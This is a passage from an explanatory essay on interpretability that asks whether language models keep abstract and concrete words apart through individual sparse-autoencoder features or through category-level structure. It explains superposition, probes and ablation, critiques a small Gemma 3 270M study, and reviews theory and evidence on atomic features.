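# Individual Features or Category-Level Structure: Where Language Models Keep Distinctions Between Kinds of Words

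## What it means to locate a word category in a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text by computing long lists of numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies these inner workings, often find that the numbers differ between kinds of words, such as concrete words, which name physical things, and abstract words, which name ideas. They then usually identify particular internal components as the detectors of each kind. A small 2026 study of Gemma 3 270M, a Google model with 270 million parameters, shows why that step is risky. The model kept abstract and concrete words apart in every format the study tried, but most of the components that favoured abstract words did so only in some formats. The components that favoured concrete words were more consistent across formats. The model therefore "represents abstractness" in the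 sense that it separates abstract words from concrete ones, but it is doubtful that most of the components identified as abstract-word detectors respond to abstractness regardless of format.

### Tokens, layers and neurons

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the standard design, as *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) describes it, each layer adds its output to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, and the model computes its prediction from the final state of that stream. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. In LLaMA3-8B, the paper's main model, each activation has 4,096 numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. Studying a word category then means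 studying where the points for its words lie.

The layers also mix in information from earlier tokens, so the same word has a different activation in each sentence. It also matters which token's activation a researcher reads. Bürger and colleagues use the last token of a statement, where information from the whole statement is available, while a study of single words may use the word's own token.

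Researchers tend to find that a neuron, meaning a single number in a layer, stands for more than one thing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues explored in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A network can store more properties than it has dimensions if it gives them directions that are not at right angles to one another.

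*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses the example of three colours in two dimensions, which can be worked through with specific coordinates. If red is at (1, 0), green at (−0.5, 0.87) and blue at (−0.5, −0.87), they stand 120 degrees apart. The test for a colour is the dot product of the point with that colour's direction (the sum of the products of matching coordinates). The point for red alone gives 1 for red and −0.5 for the other two, so a threshold at zero picks out the right colour. The first coordinate is non-zero for all three colours, so a single neuron carrying that coordinate responds to every colour. When red and green occur together, each scores only 0.5. When all three occur, the vectors cancel and the point is the same as for no colour at all. Superposition therefore works only if few properties are present at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* presents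 the basic phenomenon as likely to carry over to real networks and the detailed geometry as much less certain to do so.

### Sparse autoencoders

If properties lie along directions and not along neurons, a researcher needs a way to find the directions. The most widely used one is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In the notation of Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, with h for the activation and ĥ for its reconstruction:

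z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α · (sparsity term)

The encoder, W_enc and b_enc, turns the activation into a longer list of numbers, z. The function σ sets most of these numbers to zero; in the simplest version, it replaces every negative number with zero. Each position in z holds the strength of one feature on this input. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction in activation space. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's strength and adds up the results. In their main experiment, on GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues use dictionaries of 16,384 features and keep only the 64 strongest for each activation.

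The loss has two terms that trade off against each other. The squared error penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The sparsity term, often the sum of the feature strengths, penalizes every feature in use, and α sets the weight of this penalty. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that without the sparsity term, an SAE could reproduce activations while disentangling nothing.

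A small example shows the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and sparsity. The activation is h = (3, 0.4), and three features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same three vectors, with each entry of b_enc set to −0.5 and b_dec set to zero. Before σ, the feature strengths are 2.5, −0.1 and −1.98. After σ, only the first is nonzero, so z = (2.5, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is (2.5, 0). The squared error is 0.5² + 0.4² = 0.41. With α = 1, the sparsity term adds 2.5, for a loss of 2.91. Using z = (3, 0.4, 0) would reconstruct h perfectly but give a higher loss of 3.4. With α = 0.1, the perfect reconstruction has the lower loss, 0.34 against 0.66. Which features respond to a word therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of α.

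The loss used to train a sparse autoencoder has no term for nouns, animals or concreteness, so researchers name the features after training. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) describes the common method, which is to collect texts that activate a feature and ask a language model what they have in common. A label such as "minerals" summarizes those texts. Calling the feature a detector for minerals is a stronger claim, because it means that the feature responds to members of that category and to little else.

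### Probes, directions and subspaces

An SAE learns without labels. A probe learns from them: it is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations whose category is known. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use the linear form

p(member) = s(w · (h − μ)),

where μ is the mean activation of the training set, w is a list of learned weights and s is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. An activation counts as a member when its score w · (h − μ) is above zero. Geometrically, the probe cuts the space in two with a flat boundary, and w points straight across it.

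A probe with thousands of weights may reach high accuracy by memorising which word had which label, a particular risk with word categories. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a control task to check for this. The researcher gives each word a random label, trains the same probe again, and measures how much more accurate the probe is on the real labels than on the random ones.

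A category direction can also be found without a probe, by subtracting the average activation of the abstract words from that of the concrete words. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, show that this difference of means and the probe's weights are different kinds of object, even though both are lists of the same length. Suppose we rescale the space so that the first coordinate of every activation doubles. A difference of means of (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), but probe weights of (1, 1) must become (0.5, 1) to give the same scores as before. The angle between the two, and any conclusion based on it, therefore depends on the choice of scale.

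The linear representation hypothesis holds that models encode properties as directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version, that some properties are directions, from a strong version, that all or nearly all are. Days of the week count against the strong version. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists them among the cases where researchers found a circle, which needs a plane rather than a single direction. A plane through the origin is one kind of subspace. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) span such a plane, but so do (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), and nothing about the plane itself favors either pair. Two SAEs could therefore list different features and still describe the same subspace.

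### Changing activations and comparing feature sets

Probes and SAEs only read activations. To learn whether the model depends on what they find, a researcher has to change the activation and let the computation run on. Ablation removes something. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ablate a set of features by subtracting each one's strength times its direction:

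h′ = h − Σ zᵢdᵢ.

In the toy case above, ablating the first feature turns (3, 0.4) into (0.5, 0.4). Projecting out the direction (1, 0) gives (0, 0.4). The leftover 0.5 is part of what the SAE failed to reconstruct, so ablating a feature can leave some of the category's signal in place.

Steering instead adds a vector, usually a multiple of a category direction. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes the typical method, which builds the vector from the differences between positive and negative examples.

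Jaccard similarity measures the overlap between two sets of features as the number they share divided by the number that occur in either. The sets {1, 2, 3, 4} and {3, 4, 5, 6} share two features out of six, which gives 0.33. The meaning of a low value depends on the comparison. If one set is active on concrete words and the other on abstract words, a low value is a sign that the categories differ. If both sets are active on concrete words but in different formats, it means that the format changed the features. Set sizes also limit the score, so a set of 20 can never score above 0.2 against a set of 100. The value expected by chance is usually far lower. Tiwari and colleagues calculate that two random sets of 100 from a dictionary of 16,384 share 0.61 of a feature on average, so a small overlap can still be well above chance. Features that respond to almost any text would raise that baseline.

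### Four claims in one sentence

Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a specified model, location in the model, definition of the property and set of test data. The definition can change the result. In their example, linear probes on a model trained on records of Othello games reached only 62–75% accuracy when distinguishing black pieces from white, but 99% when distinguishing the current player's pieces from the opponent's. They also separate the formation of a representation (the property can be read from the activation) from its use (the output depends on it).

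For word categories the test data include the input format, meaning the wording or layout around an unchanged word. Once there is more than one format, "the model represents this category" can make any of four claims:

- Separation: within each format, the activations of the two categories differ, though perhaps along a different direction each time.
- Shared direction: one direction separates the categories in all the formats.
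- Shared features: the same SAE features separate them in all the formats.
- Use: the model's output depends on the direction or the features in question, so that ablation or steering changes the output in the way the category would predict.

If a feature detects a category perfectly, the category also has a shared direction. In the plain SAE above, a feature is active exactly when its encoder row multiplied by h exceeds a threshold, which is a linear rule of the kind a probe learns. A shared direction in turn implies separation, but neither implication holds in reverse.

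The claim that a model uses information does not follow from the other three claims. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a mismatch in both directions in vision models that count objects. In the middle layers, the tokens for the objects influenced the answer although a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, the count was easy to read from those tokens, but they no longer influenced the answer. Disputes over the word "representation" are often about whether it implies use. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) find that some researchers require only that a state carry information, others that the information be in a usable format, and others that the system actually use it. They decline to call any of these definitions the correct one.

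### Two formats on a plane

Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, and within each format all concrete words share one point and all abstract words share another. When the words appear alone, the concrete ones are at (1, 0) and the abstract ones are at (−1, 0). When they appear in sentences, the two points are swapped. The categories are perfectly separable within each format, but any direction that gives concrete words the higher score in one format gives them the lower score in the other, so no single direction works for both.

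In a milder case that is easier to misread, the concrete words in sentences lie at (0, 1) and the abstract words at (0, −1). A probe trained on bare words learns the horizontal direction, which gives both categories a score of 0 in sentences. The diagonal direction (1, 1), however, gives concrete words 1 and abstract words −1 in both formats. A shared direction can therefore still exist when a probe trained on one format fails on the other, and to look for one the researcher has to train on both formats together.

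Bürger and colleagues found this second pattern in work on true and false statements. A direction learned from affirmative statements failed on negated ones, but both kinds separated within a common plane. They model the activation as

h ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P,

where μ is the mean for the topic, τ is +1 for true and −1 for false, and p is +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated. The general direction t_G points from false to true in either case, and the direction t_P flips with negation. True and false affirmative statements therefore differ along t_G + t_P, and negated ones along t_G − t_P. If a probe points along the affirmative difference, the gap it finds between true and false negated statements is proportional to

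(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖².

It transfers when the general part is longer, fails when the two are equal, and gives reversed answers when the flipping part is longer.

Poulis and colleagues later tracked both parts through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and their measurements fit this arithmetic. In layers 4 to 10, probes that classified simple affirmative statements almost perfectly got nearly all negated ones wrong. At layer 7, the flipping direction accounted for about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and the general one for about 0.1. By the middle layers, the general direction was dominant and the probes transferred. This is only an analogy for word categories, since "not" changes what a sentence asserts, while a change of format should leave the word unchanged. But it shows that whether a direction transfers can depend on the layer.

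Two formats can share a direction that separates the categories without sharing any SAE features. Suppose a word's horizontal coordinate encodes its category and its vertical coordinate encodes its format. Concrete words lie at (0.8, 0.6) when bare and at (0.8, −0.6) in a sentence, and abstract words lie at (−0.8, 0.6) and (−0.8, −0.6). The horizontal direction separates the categories equally well in both formats. But if an SAE has one feature for each of the four points, concrete words activate one feature when bare and a different one in sentences, so the Jaccard similarity between the two sets of features is 0. Tiwari and colleagues' approximation of a probe's score, Σ zᵢ(w · dᵢ), gives the general reason. The score is a sum over features, and different features can contribute the same total.

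Another four-feature dictionary, with the directions left, right, up and down, would keep category and format separate. It would describe the bare concrete words with two features, at strengths 0.8 and 0.6, giving a sparsity penalty of 1.4, compared with 1 for the fused dictionary. Both dictionaries reconstruct the words perfectly, so the fused dictionary, whose features change with the format, has the lower loss.

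### Three views of where a category resides

On the individual-feature view, a category is located in particular features that respond to its members and to little else, and a good SAE recovers them. These features should stay the same when the format changes, though other features may change.

The category-level view locates a word category in a direction, a subspace or a pattern of distances that belongs to the category's activations as a group. On this view, SAE features are one of many possible descriptions of that structure, and they can change between formats or SAE training runs while the structure remains.

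On the contextual view, a word has no fixed position because context moves each concept differently, as Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) write in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*. A separation between word categories is therefore a property of the words in a particular format, and a new format may require a new description.

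## Abstract and concrete words in Gemma 3 270M

CharlesL, an independent interpretability researcher, published the 2026 study of Gemma 3 270M in two posts on the forum LessWrong. The first post compared the SAE features that ten abstract and ten concrete words activated, and the second put the same words into other formats. CharlesL concluded that the contrast is more like a property of the category than a fixed set of feature detectors. The data do not establish this, because neither post tests whether one direction separates the categories in every format, and 57 features favoured the concrete words in at least four of the five formats.

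### Where the contrast came from

CharlesL was originally looking for a representation of controversy. *Does GPT-2 Represent Controversy* describes an experiment on GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, with 20 prompts such as "Socialism is" and "Cloning is". Five topics were politically controversial, five morally controversial, five neutral and abstract, and five neutral and concrete. The activations at the last token were so similar that comparing them revealed nothing until CharlesL subtracted the average activation from each one. The prompts then formed groups in the model's last layer, but the main contrast seemed to be "abstract-social vs. concrete-physical" rather than controversy.

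Subtracting the average activation makes the adjusted activations sum to zero, so the dot products between different prompts must average below zero. This guarantees some contrast, but the subtraction doesn't determine which prompts end up together. The grouping is therefore still a finding, though a tentative one because each group has only five prompts.

The later posts dropped "social" from the label "abstract-social", but the abstract words that the posts mention are still political or social. They include immigration policy, censorship, governance, privacy, inequality and bioethics. The concrete words include limestone, volcano, blood, granite and atmosphere. A feature that responds to politics would therefore count as a feature for abstract words. Testing abstract words with no social content, such as "symmetry" or "infinity", would help show whether a feature responds to abstractness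 or to social content.

### The model and its dictionaries

According to Google's *Introducing Gemma 3 270M*, 170 million of the model's parameters are in the table that turns tokens into vectors, which leaves only 100 million for the layers. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained the SAEs as part of *Gemma Scope 2*, which covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models. CharlesL used dictionaries of about 16,000 features and took the main measurements at layer 15, about 85% of the way through the network.

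In these SAEs each feature has its own positive threshold θ, which training adjusts, and the function σ from the encoder is

σ(x) = x if x > θ, and 0 otherwise.

CharlesL counted a feature as active if its strength was above zero, which here means it had passed its threshold. A feature that barely passed on one word counted as much as one that dominated the activation.

McDougall and colleagues also used Matryoshka training, a method described in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The first few features in the dictionary must reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger set that includes them must do the same, and so on up to the full dictionary. The early features therefore have to be useful on many inputs. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes them as broad and frequent, while later ones can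 specialize. The twelve features that CharlesL mentions by number all lie between 7 and 437 in a dictionary of about 16,000, so they probably belong to the broad group. Narrow detectors for a kind of word would be more likely to appear later in the dictionary.

The choice of dictionary could also affect the results. CharlesL used only one width and lists this as a limitation. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the model card for the SAEs of a larger Gemma 3 model, generally recommends 64,000 or 256,000 features. The release also includes some SAEs that differ only in their seed, which could be used to check whether the same features appear again.

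### The first post

The plain "X is" prompts from the GPT-2 experiment produced too much similarity for CharlesL's purposes because the model seemed to treat each one as the start of a definition. The new prompts had more content, for example "A nuance of the debate over immigration policy is" (abstract) and "One of the molecules that makes up limestone is" (concrete).

At layer 15, the sets of features active on the abstract and concrete prompts had a Jaccard similarity of 0.102. Of the four other contrasts CharlesL tested, social against nonsocial (0.083) and formal against informal separated clearly. Positive against negative and animate against inanimate gave 0.28–0.29, which CharlesL treated as weak separation. The features for different contrasts overlapped very little, which CharlesL took as a sign that the model represents the contrasts as independent dimensions.

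No single feature represented "abstract" or "concrete". Features on the abstract side included 116, labelled as qualification, and 200, labelled as problems, while those on the concrete side included 230, for composition, and 437, for geology. The two sides shared nearly half their features at layer 5, were mostly separate by layer 9, and overlapped even less at layers 12 and 15. Each layer has its own SAE, however, so this trend reflects differences between the SAEs as well as changes in the model.

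The main weakness is that each category had its own sentence. By the final "is", the model has combined information from all the earlier words, so one would expect a qualification feature after "nuance" and a composition feature after "molecules that makes up", whatever word fills the gap. Putting limestone into the debate sentence and immigration policy into the molecule sentence would have separated the effect of the word from the effect of the template. The small overlap between contrasts has the same problem, because CharlesL wrote separate prompts for each contrast.

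### The same words in other formats

A reader suggested trying bare words, sentences from a text corpus and variations on "X is". CharlesL tested all three in the second post, using the same 20 words. The tests included the original sentences and four generic formats, which for limestone were "Limestone is", "Describe limestone:", "Tell me about limestone" and "The concept of limestone". The corpus test used about 280 Wikipedia sentences.

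Jaccard similarity makes the overlap look smaller than it is. If two sets each have n features and share s of them, the number in either set is 2n − s, so

J = s / (2n − s), which gives s / n = 2J / (1 + J).

For sets of unequal size, the same formula gives the shared number as a fraction of the average set size.

| Comparison | Jaccard similarity | Fraction shared |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract/concrete, first post | 0.102 | 19% |
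| Abstract/concrete, original sentences in second post | 0.059 | 11% |
| Abstract/concrete, four generic formats | about 0.17–0.24 | 29–39% |
| Abstract/concrete, bare words | 0.154 | 27% |
| Abstract/concrete, Wikipedia sentences | 0.325 | 49% |
| Positive/negative and animate/inanimate, first post | 0.28–0.29 | 44–45% |

The separation does not depend on the original templates, since "Limestone is" and its abstract counterparts still activated mostly different features, but the templates did exaggerate it. They activated only 90 features on the abstract side, compared with 244 to 288 in the generic formats, and the overlap was far lower. Changing the format alone raised the score from 0.059 to as much as 0.24, most of the way to the scores of the contrasts that CharlesL had called weak. The ranking of contrasts in the first post may therefore partly reflect differences between the prompts.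 The two scores for the original sentences also differ, at 0.102 and 0.059, and the second post gives the concrete example as "One of the components of limestone is", with no mention of molecules.

In the Wikipedia sentences, the sets share about half of their features, and their score of 0.325 is higher than the scores for the weak contrasts. CharlesL argued that the separation remained because 0.325 is well below 0.5, but 0.5 is a lenient standard, since sets with that score share two-thirds of their features.

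The Wikipedia score is also hard to compare with the others because a set that pools more contexts contains more features. Suppose every feature is active at random on 2% of tokens, regardless of category. Its chance p of being active at least once is 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 0.18 over ten prompts and 0.94 over 140 sentences. A feature is in both sets with probability p² and in at least one with probability 2p − p², so the Jaccard similarity should be about p / (2 − p), which is 0.10 for ten prompts per side and 0.89 for 140 sentences per side. The rise from 0.154 to 0.325 could therefore occur even if the separation did not weaken.

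By the same calculation, ten prompts per side can give a score of only 0.10 even when the categories make no difference. Real features are not random in this way, since prompts in one format share many of them, but the scores still need a baseline. The obvious one is the overlap between two halves of a single category, such as five concrete words and the other five. If that were as low as the overlap between five concrete and five abstract words, the score would show only that different words activate different features. Neither post reports such a comparison.

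CharlesL's error estimates show the effect of pooling. The bootstrap interval for the Wikipedia score runs from 0.264 to 0.315, which excludes the score. A bootstrap resamples the data with replacement, so a typical sample contains only about 63% of the distinct items. Fewer distinct sentences activate fewer features, which lowers the overlap. CharlesL noted this bias but did not correct it. It probably affects the smaller experiments too, since the interval for bare words, 0.113 to 0.170, extends much further below the score of 0.154 than above it.

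In a Wikipedia article, the words before "limestone" are likely to be about rocks, and the activation at "limestone" carries information from them. Some of the separation between abstract and concrete words in Wikipedia sentences may therefore come from the article's subject rather than from the words themselves.

### Which features stayed the same

To study single features, CharlesL called a feature biased if its average strength was at least twice as high for one category as for the other, with a minimum strength of 50. A feature was robust if it was biased in at least four of the five prompt formats. Of the 57 robust features biased toward concrete words, 33 were biased in all five formats, compared with 4 of the 18 biased toward abstract words.

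CharlesL looked up the robust features on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE features with texts that activate them. About 70% of the concrete features concerned physical or perceptible things, including biological classification, blood, astronomy, woodwork and mineralogy. The other 30% looked like accidents of the word list. Feature 83, for example, responds to the letter m, which several of the concrete words contain. The abstract features were similarly mixed. Those for problems and comparison had already appeared in the first post, but two others, one for AI and technology and one for gender and culture, seemed to follow particular topics. CharlesL estimated that about 40 concrete and 12 or 13 abstract features would remain without the accidents.

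Changing the format cannot remove accidents such as the letter m in "limestone", because all five formats use the same words. It also cannot show that a feature responds to the category. A feature with a strength of 500 on "blood" and zero on the other 19 words would average 50 on the concrete words, which meets the minimum if that applies to averages, and zero on the abstract words. It would count as biased towards concrete words in every format, though it detects only "blood". Testing the features on words from each category that were not used to choose them would be more informative than adding formats.

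The roughly threefold difference between the two sides remains after removing the accidents. CharlesL suggested that physical objects have fairly fixed properties, while abstract ideas depend on their relations and context. That is plausible, but with only ten words per side, the difference could also come from peculiarities of the list. Larger studies of concreteness and context test the explanation better. The fixed minimum of 50 could also contribute, because if abstract features tend to be weaker, more of them would fall below it in at least one format.

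All 75 robust features were also active in the Wikipedia sentences, which CharlesL called the strongest result of the robustness tests. This is weak evidence because, as CharlesL acknowledged, the test did not check whether the features still favoured the same category. Even the letter-m feature passed. A feature can also easily be active somewhere in 280 sentences. If each of the 75 features were active at random on 2% of tokens, and one sentence were enough to count, the chance that all of them would appear is about 77%. Some features are active far more often than that. Neuronpedia reports that feature 40 in a layer-15 dictionary of this width is active on 6.187% of tokens, although the words it promotes most include "windscreen", "tailgate" and "grille".

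### Bare words and words with several meanings

The main evidence against fixed detectors comes from comparing words alone with the same words in full prompts. CharlesL measured each feature's bias in both settings and found a correlation of 0.211 between the two sets of biases. A linear prediction from the bare words would therefore account for less than 5% of the variation in bias between features in full prompts (0.211² ≈ 0.045).

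Some of this mismatch may come from the procedure. With ten words per side, each bias is a noisy estimate, and noise lowers a correlation even if the features behave identically in both formats. The input also changed, since the example given for full prompts is "immigration policy" but the bare input is "immigration". The last token changed too, from the verb in a prompt like "Limestone is" to part of the target word when that word appears alone. The generic formats differ from one another in the same way, since "Describe limestone:" ends in a colon and "Tell me about limestone" ends in the target word. For the Wikipedia sentences, CharlesL deliberately switched to reading at the target word. Reading every format at the word's last token would have kept the position constant.

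Ten of the 20 words split into several tokens. For example, "limestone" becomes "lim" and "estone". CharlesL expected this to weaken the correlation, but it was 0.384 for these words and 0.080 for single-token words. The proposed explanation is polysemy, where one word has several senses. The single-token words include "justice", "bridge" and "trunk", while split words such as "limestone" and "bioethics" are more specific. A full prompt might settle which sense of "trunk" is meant, and so change which features the word activates.

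The comparison does not isolate the number of senses. Single-token words tend to be common and short, and either property could affect the result. A split word also provides some context, because the model has already processed "lim" when it reaches "estone", whereas "trunk" has no earlier part. Each correlation uses only ten words across both categories. A proper test would compare words with one sense to words with several, matched for frequency and token count.

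### Category or fixed detectors

CharlesL concludes that the features change but that the category has something constant behind them. The correlation of 0.211 bears on the first claim. To support the second, the study would need to find a direction that separates the categories in every format. Separate overlap scores cannot provide that direction, as the example of two formats on a plane showed.

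The robust features come closest to providing such a direction. The summed strength of the 33 features that favoured concrete words in all five formats is at least twice as high for the average concrete word as for the average abstract word in every format. But the scores of individual words may still overlap, and the 33 features were chosen because they favoured concrete words in this same set of words. The sum also uses the same features in every format, so if it also separated new words, that would be evidence for fixed detectors and against CharlesL's conclusion.

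As CharlesL points out, neither post involves ablation or steering, so the results don't show whether the model uses any of these features to predict the next word.

The overlap scores still make it likely that Gemma 3 270M distinguishes these two groups of words in every format, but without a baseline it is unclear how much of the distinction is due to abstractness. The robust concrete features fit the individual-feature view, at least for particular topics such as minerals, while the scarcity of robust abstract features fits the contextual view. The study tested the category-level view, which CharlesL favoured, the least. A researcher could test it with the same model and dictionary by computing the difference between the concrete and abstract averages in one format and checking whether it separates new words in another.

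## The case for individual features

Supporters of the individual-feature view argue that if a model builds each activation from a few concepts out of a very large stock, there is only one compact way to list those concepts, so a good SAE should find them one by one. Researchers have found features that respond to the same landmark or grammatical category in many languages, and that change the model's output when amplified. The evidence is strongest for specific topics and grammar. For broad categories such as sensory or social words, many of the features researchers have identified respond to something narrower, such as food or family.

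### Why a good dictionary should find the concepts

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) start from the linear representation hypothesis and superposition. They argue that anyone who accepts both should use dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, to find the directions that represent concepts.

This leaves a gap, because a dictionary can reconstruct activations well and still list the wrong directions. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, try to close it with a proof. They write the vector for a text x as

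f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M,

where each a is the direction of one concept and each z is its strength, which is never negative. There are more concepts than dimensions, but at most K of them have a strength above zero in any one text. The directions must also be far enough apart. If A is the matrix with the directions as its columns, then for every list of numbers v with at most 2K non-zero entries,

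‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖, with γ > 0.

The limit is 2K because two lists of K strengths can differ in up to 2K places. If two different lists produced the same activation, their difference would produce zero, which the condition rules out, so the activation determines the strengths. In the earlier example of three colours in two dimensions, the condition holds if only one colour occurs at a time, since no mixture of two colours cancels out. It fails if two can occur together, because the condition then covers mixtures of all three, some of which cancel out.

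Peng and colleagues prove that if every combination of K concepts also occurs, and the concepts' strengths vary freely, no other dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer features per text. A dictionary with fewer entries must use at least twice as many features on some texts, and one with the same size and sparsity must contain the same features, except for their order. They call these unique features atomic.

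The plane described earlier had no preferred pair of directions because the points could lie anywhere on it. If every activation lies on one of the two axes, the pair (1, 0) and (0, 1) describes each point with one feature, while the rotated pair needs two. Sparsity can therefore identify a set of directions that the subspace alone does not determine.

The theory assumes that strengths vary freely. In the fused dictionary example, they were fixed at 0.8 for category and 0.6 for format, so one feature for each pairing of category and format was enough. If the two strengths had varied independently from word to word, four fixed directions used one at a time could not have reconstructed the points. If the theory is right, training favors separating a category from its format in an SAE only when the two vary independently in the training text.

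The proof assumes, rather than shows, that activations are sparse and linear. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of the conclusion could count against the hypothesis, since real SAEs do not all find the same features. Two SAEs for Llama 3 8B that differed only in their seed shared just 30% of their features, according to earlier work cited in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

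### Four predictions

Peng and colleagues' answer is that real SAEs are too small to list every concept, so they list the common ones first. Let pᵢ be the probability that concept i is present in a text, and T(m) the sum of these probabilities for all concepts rarer than the m-th most common. An SAE with m features, trained to a low loss with suitable sparsity, recovers concept i if

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m),

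where C is a constant. If the probabilities fall with the square of a concept's rank, the number of concepts this guarantees grows only with the square root of m. For a dictionary of 16,384 features, that is 128 times an unknown constant. Peng and colleagues call the guarantee fairly weak, though the SAEs in their simulations recovered a much larger share.

*A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, sets out four predictions. To test them, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, Nemotron and one from Google's Gemini family. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector.

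If the theory is right, features in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. Peng and colleagues counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity (the dot product after scaling both to length 1) was at least 0.7. Of the 4,096 directions in a small SAE, 73% for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger SAEs. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions, the size of the Gemini vectors, almost always have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so chance cannot explain these matches.

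SAEs trained on different texts should also share the features that are common in both. Between 26% and 59% of SAE directions matched across pairs of training sets. For comparison, Peng and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. At most 15% of those directions matched, and the median was 1%. Similarities between the training sets therefore do not fully explain the SAE matches.

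The prediction most relevant to word categories is that a large enough SAE should have a feature for a parent category as well as features for its members. Peng and colleagues tested this with hierarchies of letter prefixes, places and species. For each label, they chose the best feature on one set of texts and scored it on another. At every level of the hierarchy, the average score was highest in SAEs with about 65,000 or 131,000 features. The largest Gemini SAE also contained chains of features, such as food, potatoes and hash browns. In smaller SAEs, a parent feature sometimes missed many of its members, but this effect disappeared when Peng and colleagues let those SAEs use more features per text.

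Finally, SAEs for different models should share features. Directions from two models are not comparable, so Peng and colleagues compared when the features were active. About 11,000 of the 131,072 features in each SAE, including features for trade tariffs and mechanical bearings, had a partner in the other SAE whose activity correlated with theirs at 0.7 or higher. This is far more than chance would produce, but only 8% of each dictionary.

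These results suggest that at least some SAE features are not arbitrary. But an embedding summarizes a whole text, so the tests do not show whether a feature for a word stays active when the surrounding wording changes. Most studies of word categories examine the residual stream, which Peng and colleagues name as a natural next step.

### The same features in other languages and images

Changing the language is a stricter test than changing "Limestone is" to "Describe limestone:", because it replaces the word itself as well as the words around it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* made this kind of evidence well known. In May 2024 it was unclear whether SAEs would work on large models. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained three on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized commercial model. The largest had about 34 million features.

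Nearly all of one feature's strongest activations were on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. When Templeton and colleagues gave the model the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Russian, Greek and Vietnamese, this feature had the highest average activation of any feature in every language. It also responded to images of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. Other features covered whole categories. One responded to transit infrastructure, including trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes.

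Templeton and colleagues chose these examples because they were easy to interpret, and say the examples do not represent the dictionary as a whole. They also found it easier to check that an active feature matched its label than to check that the feature was active for every instance of what the label describes.

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, tested more systematically whether languages share features. They studied grammatical properties such as number, gender and tense in 23 languages, using Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, a model designed to be multilingual. For each property and language, they trained a probe on the middle layer and estimated which SAE features influenced the probe most. They then compared the 32 most influential features across languages.

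The overlap between languages reached a Jaccard similarity of 50%. Two sets of 32 features with that score share about 21, whereas two random sets from a dictionary of this size would rarely share one. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Brinkmann and colleagues picked the features separately for each language, so the selection did not force them to overlap. A coincidence of spelling, like the letter-m feature in the Gemma 3 270M study, is also unlikely to explain the overlap across so many languages.

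However, the features were not perfectly specific. The sets for different grammatical properties overlapped by 13.9% on average, and those for singular and masculine by 40.6%. Brinkmann and colleagues attribute the larger figure to words that express both properties at once, such as the French pronoun "il". A single feature for such a combination would help both probes without detecting either property on its own.

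### Features chosen because they separate the test words

A researcher who searches thousands of features for those that separate two lists of words will find some even if no feature represents the category. Suppose 1,000 features have nothing to do with concreteness, and each is active on three of the 20 words in the Gemma 3 270M study. There are 1,140 ways to choose three words from 20, and 120 of them use only concrete words, so about 105 of the 1,000 features would respond only to concrete words by chance. On new words, these features would favour abstract words as often as concrete ones.

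In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) came close to checking features for word categories on new words. They mainly asked whether language models connect abstract words to the senses, emotions and social life as people do. They looked for these categories inside Gemma 3 4B and 12B using SAEs from Gemma Scope 2, which also supplied the dictionaries for the smaller Gemma.

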